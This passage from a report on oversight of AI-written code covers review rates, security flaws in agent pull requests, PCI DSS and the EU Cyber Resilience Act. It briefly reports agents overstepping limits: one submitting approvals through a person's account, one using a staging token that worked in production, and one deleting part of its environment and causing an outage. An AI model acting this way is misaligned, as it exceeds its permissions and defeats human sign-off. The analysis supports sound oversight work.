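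The difference between agent and human changes almost vanished in repositories that had both kinds of pull request. People took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agent pull requests and 30.8% of the human ones, counting unreviewed requests in both totals. The low overall figure may therefore come mostly from the kind of project that relies on agents, where fewer colleagues may be available to review anything. But about a quarter of people's comments on agent changes in these repositories were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix an error, compared with under 2% of their comments on human changes.

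Some evidence suggests that agent code takes people more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code. But among the 717 pull requests inspected by hand for *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), only 15.4% of the merged ones needed explicit involvement from a reviewer. A pull request that needs no correction may be good, or the reviewer may not have looked closely.

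Changes meant to improve security can also add flaws. Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, used Semgrep to scan the code before and after each of 675 security-related agent pull requests. Semgrep reported new issues in 104 of them, including a total of 48 hardcoded credentials. Developers had merged 52.4% of the 675, including many of those with reported issues. The reports are unconfirmed, and more than a third concern slow text-search patterns that an attacker could use to overload a program.

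Even a formal approval may not mean that a person made the decision. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) reports that at the start-up Bashi AI, where Manji was technical lead, 71 of 263 merges over two weeks in October 2026 had no approval other than one that an agent had submitted through Manji's account.

### What developers report about their habits

Repository records can't show how carefully anyone read a change, so researchers also ask developers. Liu and colleagues cite the 2025 Stack Overflow survey, in which 84% of professional developers said they used AI coding tools or planned to. This figure doesn't show whether they check the code. Liu and colleagues also cite a finding by Sabouri and colleagues that developers kept 52% of AI suggestions after reviewing them. Developers evidently reject a lot of AI code, but the figure doesn't show how thoroughly they examined the code they kept.

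The company's two other engineers both told Manji that review mattered when it tested a change against something outside the code. Two people are too few to establish a habit, but their answers fit the earlier finding that agents struggle most with flaws that depend on what an app is for.

Agarwal and colleagues studied opinions about code review in a much larger collection of 3,100 articles and Reddit discussions. They had AI models sort the material, then built a theory from it by hand. Their theory is that the effect of agents on software depends mainly on the reviewers' expertise and on how a team organises its reviews. They treat the material as argument, not as proof of what developers do, because people with strong opinions write more and some of the articles come from companies that sell review tools.

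They also cite a result that conflicts with their own. Yu and colleagues found that individual reviewers approved more agent changes and commented less over time. Both findings could be true if more projects now require a review while each reviewer gradually becomes less careful.

### Following a prototype into production

None of these studies tracks a group of prototypes from first commit to production and records whether anyone reviewed the code again. Liu and colleagues, Rahman and colleagues, and the pull request studies all examine projects that already had some following. Deng and colleagues traced flaws back to their first appearance, but only in apps that were already live.

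Waseem and colleagues ran a security scanner on seven prototype products of 500 to 6,000 lines each, and it reported 970 issues, 801 of them of high severity. Unsafe handling of input and files, together with exposed credentials, made up more than 70%. The results come from a single scan and the researchers don't describe them as confirmed, so they show what issues a prototype may contain but not what happens to those issues after release.

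Manji covers one product from the first day of its repository. The team merged 442 of its 786 pull requests during a setup period when administrators could skip the required approval, and most of those merges skipped it. The study checks whether each change had approval when it was merged, so it can't show whether anyone later went back to the early code.

Researchers studying prototypes would need to know when the software first served real users or held real data, and when someone next reviewed it. Git records neither date. App-building platforms probably record when a maker first published an app, but the renewals page held real customer records before anyone published it. Researchers would have to ask the makers for these dates, ideally while they still remember them.

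The survival rate from established projects probably understates how many flaws remain in such software. In those projects, issues disappear because people keep working on the code. Work on many of the projects that Deng and colleagues collected stopped within days, and a flaw in an app that nobody edits remains as long as the app is online.

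## Rules that require checks before release

Git doesn't record when a prototype starts serving real users, and often people don't either. Two existing sets of rules still impose duties before release. PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, requires a code review before software enters production. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) requires manufacturers to meet security requirements before they first supply a digital product in the EU.

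### The payment-card standard

PCI DSS covers organisations that store, process or transmit payment card data, and systems that could affect the security of that data. Banks and card companies impose it by contract. The renewals page shows names, email addresses and renewal dates, so it could fall outside the standard if a payment company holds all the card numbers. If the card numbers were instead in the same customer database, which the administrator's key opens, the standard would apply even if only the support manager's colleagues used the page. The standard covers software an organisation develops for its own use, according to the text of version 4.0.1 reproduced on the website WithPCI.

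WithPCI's *6.2.3 Bespoke and custom software is reviewed prior to being released* says that an organisation must review the code of custom software for vulnerabilities, and correct what it finds, before releasing the software into production or to customers. A reviewer would have found the missing login on the renewals page within minutes.

The support manager could not have done this review herself. Under requirement 6.2.3.1, also reproduced by WithPCI, a manual reviewer must be someone other than the code's author and must know secure coding practices, and management must approve the change. She could argue that the agent was the author, but she would still not know secure coding practices. These conditions apply only to manual reviews, so the review could be automated instead, though AI reviewers miss many flaws.

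Under WithPCI's *Requirement 6.5.3*, organisations must separate test environments from production and enforce the separation with access controls, not just a written policy. The support manager's experiment fails this requirement because it could use a production key from the start. PocketOS's staging environment would also have failed, because the agent found a token there that worked in production.

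WithPCI's *Requirement 6.5.4* adds that organisations must divide roles so that only reviewed and approved changes reach production. Small teams in which one person does several jobs may use other procedures to achieve the same accountability.

According to WithPCI, the standard also prohibits live card numbers in a test environment unless that environment has all the protection required for card data. If the 4,000 copied records included card numbers, the page would have broken this rule on its first afternoon.

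WithPCI's *Requirement 6.5.6* also requires a system's owner to remove test data and test accounts before the system goes into production. The renewals page has neither, because all its data is real. The rule fits better with the IPC project from the audit of 200 apps, where an agent had left a working email address and password in the login code.

Requirement 8.6.2 bans hardcoded passwords in scripts, configuration files and custom code, but only for application and system accounts that a person can log in to. The administrator's key breaks this rule if a person can also use it to log in to such an account. The rule may not cover a key that only programs can use, although a thief could do just as much damage with it.

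The code review and the removal of test data are required only before a release. The rules on separation, live card numbers and hardcoded passwords apply all the time, so the renewals page breaks them even if nobody releases it. This makes them more useful when experimental code gradually drifts into production, provided someone finds the page.

An outside assessor could easily miss a page that appears on no list. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Can PCI DSS compliance be determined by testing only pre-production environments* explains that an assessor can't complete an assessment until the environment is in use, so the outside assessment comes after the release. The company must also confirm that it meets all the applicable requirements after a "significant change", according to Cloudaware's list of the version 4.0 requirements. Connecting a new page to the card database might qualify,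 but the support manager would have to recognise this and tell someone.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer places a product on the market when it first supplies it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. This can include free products. According to non-binding European Commission guidance from July 2026, summarised in the law firm Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), standalone software is on the market once its manufacturing phase is complete and the manufacturer first supplies it commercially. Further downloads of the same version don't count as new placements, but an update that changes the product's purpose or significantly raises its risk may count as one.

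Before placing a product on the market, the manufacturer must assess its security risks, document them and declare that the product meets the requirements. For most products, manufacturers can do this check themselves. Where the requirements apply, the product must have:

- no known exploitable vulnerabilities
- a secure default configuration, unless the manufacturer and a business customer agree otherwise for a tailor-made product
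- protection against unauthorised access, such as a login
- access to no more data than its purpose requires

A database that lets strangers read every table until someone changes a setting would be hard to defend as a secure default. The rule on known exploitable vulnerabilities is less clear. The European Union defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary could effectively use under practical conditions. It doesn't define "known", so a vibe coder who has never looked for flaws might claim to know of none.

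That would be a weak excuse, because the manufacturer must also test the product regularly and consider how people are likely to use it, not only how it intends them to. A comment like "TODO: add login before sharing" would weaken the excuse further, since it shows that someone had recorded the problem. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

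The act lets manufacturers supply unfinished software that doesn't comply, but only for the limited period that testing requires. The software must carry a visible sign stating that it doesn't comply and will be available only for testing. A "beta" label alone doesn't convey that. The act's introductory text adds that manufacturers should assess the risks first and meet the security requirements as far as possible. The exception doesn't cover safety components.

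This comes closer than anything in PCI DSS to a rule about prototypes that stay in use. A test version that customers have relied on for three years would no longer qualify. But the act sets no maximum number of days, so the manufacturer is the first to judge when testing has ended, and it may avoid considering the question.

### What applies now

The release requirements don't apply until 11 December 2027. A product already on the market by then has to meet them only if the manufacturer substantially modifies it afterwards. A hastily built app that goes on sale in 2026 could therefore avoid the design requirements as long as its later changes stay small.

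Reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, and they include products already on sale. A manufacturer must report severe security incidents and any vulnerability in its product that an attacker is actively exploiting. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, gives the deadlines:

| Report | Deadline |
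|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware |
| Fuller notification with a first assessment | 72 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware |
| Final report on a vulnerability | 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure is available |
| Final report on a severe incident | One month after the 72-hour notification |

Markovic (2026) reports in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that the agency's reporting platform is running. The deadlines for reporting a vulnerability start only when the manufacturer learns of reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it. A warning from a researcher, like the one Palmer sent to Lovable, would not start them by itself.

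EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, marks the Cyber Resilience Act as changed. The act's current consolidated version still carries the original publication date of 20 November 2024, which suggests a correction rather than a later amendment. On 27 July 2026, the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* gave the same dates for reporting and for the main duties. It mentioned the Digital Omnibus, a package of simplifications proposed in November 2025, but announced no delay to the act.

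### Websites, internal tools and hobby projects

Most of the apps described so far would fall outside the act because they are websites. According to Orrick, the act covers only software that users receive and operate on their side, so it generally doesn't cover software that runs remotely. This would exclude Moltbook and most sites built with Lovable. Another EU law, NIS2, covers cloud services, but generally only those of medium-sized and larger companies.

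The act's introductory text gives the example of a phone app that needs a database provided through the manufacturer's own service, and it treats that service as part of the product. The same open table of customer records could therefore break the act's requirements behind a phone app but not behind a web page. This distinction follows from the act's purpose, which is to regulate products, but it is a poor measure of risk because a stranger could read the records either way.

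Internal tools also appear to be out of scope, because a company that builds a tool for its own staff isn't supplying it on the market. The Commission's guidance also excludes the systems a manufacturer uses to manage its own personnel and customers from the remote services that count as part of a product. The renewals page is both a website and an internal tool. Data protection law still applies to its customer records.

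The act doesn't cover hobby projects that involve no commercial activity. A free app can still count as commercial if people must hand over personal data to use it, unless the maker uses the data only to improve security, compatibility or interoperability. A donation link alone doesn't make a project commercial. Linkable's $2 fee probably would have made it commercial, but the act would still have excluded it because it was a website. If the maker of a free hobby phone app starts charging for it, the act can begin to apply that day, even though the code hasn't changed.

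### Tools that nobody releases

The renewals page drifted into use without anyone supplying it to a customer or asking to release it. Rules that a company writes for itself can use other triggers, as this comparison shows:

| Rule | What sets it off | Who must notice | What happens if use grows gradually |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS code review | A release into production or to customers | The company | Nothing prompts the review |
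| PCI DSS ban on live card numbers in tests | Card numbers in a test environment | The company, or later its assessor | The tool breaks the rule from the start, but someone has to find it |
| Cyber Resilience Act | The first commercial supply in the EU | The manufacturer | The act doesn't apply to an internal tool |
| Register of employee-built apps | A new entry | The maker, or staff who search for unlisted apps | The tool stays invisible until someone lists it |
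| Expiry date | The date itself | Nobody, if the tool or its key stops working automatically | Someone has to decide whether to renew it |
| Named owner | A question, a fault or the owner's departure | The owner | The owner may not know who else uses the tool |
| Sign-off on agent-written changes | A request to merge or deploy a change | The approver | No request means no sign-off |

Since 31 March 2025, PCI DSS requirement 6.3.2 has required organisations to keep an inventory of their custom software, according to HALOCK's *What is the new PCI DSS v4.0.1 software catalog mandate*. A form that asks employees to declare what they have built is likely to miss the renewals page, because the support manager would probably not think of an afternoon's work as custom software. Administrators could find more tools by checking which keys have read the customer database and which apps exist in the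 company's accounts on app-building platforms. They would still miss an app in a personal account that uses an exported copy of the data.

An expiry date is the only rule in the table that makes gradual drift noticeable without anyone having to watch for it. Suppose the company had given the support manager a key that stopped working after 30 days. If she had forgotten the page by then, the key would have expired harmlessly, though someone would still have had to delete the copied records. If finance was using the list, the page would have failed and somebody would have asked for a new key. The company could then have asked who used the page and why it had no login.

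An expiry date on a key can break something important at a bad time. A warning a week earlier would help, but only if it goes to someone who still works at the company, which is one reason to name an owner. If the owner can renew the key with one click, renewal can also become a monthly habit, and no one will look at the code. A company could allow one easy renewal and require a review before the second, since a tool that people still need after 60 days is probably no longer an experiment.

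### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

Amazon is the best-known company said to require sign-off on agent-written changes, but it denies having the rule. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's retail business had called engineers to a meeting about recent outages. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes the briefing note, which described a "trend of incidents" and named "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The note also mentioned new uses of AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established."

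Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, reportedly set out the rule in an email. According to Rogelberg's (2026) summary of the report in *‘Proceed with caution’*, senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* describes the requirement as already in force.

Amazon told Rogelberg that it has no such requirement. It described the meeting as a regular weekly review and said only one of the incidents discussed was related to AI and none involved AI-written code. Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding* (2026) also reports that Amazon disputed the new process. The quoted documents make it plausible that managers at least proposed the rule, but Amazon's denial is specific and nobody has published a policy that contradicts it, so the case can't show how such a rule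 works in practice.

Even if Amazon had adopted it, the rule would not have applied to someone like the support manager, who isn't an engineer and never asks to merge code, or to agents that act on live systems without submitting code. Tech Brew recounts an earlier Financial Times report that Amazon's coding agent Kiro caused a 13-hour outage in December by "deleting and then recreating" part of its environment. Amazon blamed human error, and PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* notes that the company tends to describe such incidents as problems of access. If that description is right, narrower permissions would have done more to prevent them than a second reviewer.

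### The cost of checking

The main objection to all these rules is that they use up the time that agents save. PC Gamer complains that Amazon wants more human oversight with fewer people, and Rogelberg reports that the company cut 16,000 jobs in January. Senior engineers who must approve other people's changes have less time for their own work. A tool built in one afternoon may not be worth a review that takes two days to arrange.

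Agarwal and colleagues' data on pull requests gives some idea of the delay, as the median time to merge an agent's change grew from minutes to hours while human review became more common. Other things changed over the same period, and most of the time was probably spent waiting rather than working. The projects were also established ones with reviewers available, and the support manager has no reviewers.

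A more serious worry is that strict checks will lead people to hide their experiments, though the evidence for this is only indirect. Red Access found exposed company tools while studying unauthorised AI use, and GitGuardian describes consultants who build prototypes in personal accounts. Both show that people work out of sight, but not that release checks are the reason, since these people may not have known any checks existed. At Bashi AI, most merges skipped the required approval while administrators could bypass it, which suggests that even professional programmers avoid a check when they easily can.

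The objection is much weaker for automatic checks. GitHub's push protection has reduced leaks of the keys it recognises, and it takes almost none of a developer's time unless it finds something. Safer platform defaults don't need a reviewer. EU lawmakers accepted part of the objection. They allowed unfinished software so that manufacturers could test it before the formal assessment, and they exempted small companies from fines for missing the 24-hour reporting deadline.

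A company could reduce the work further by requiring checks when someone requests real data, instead of before a release. The support manager could then build whatever she liked with invented customer data. To use real data, she would ask an administrator for a key that reads only the necessary fields and expires after a month. The request would add the page to the register and record its owner before anyone depended on it. This works only if employees can't get the data another way, so the company would first have to revoke administrator keys like the one her colleague sent her.
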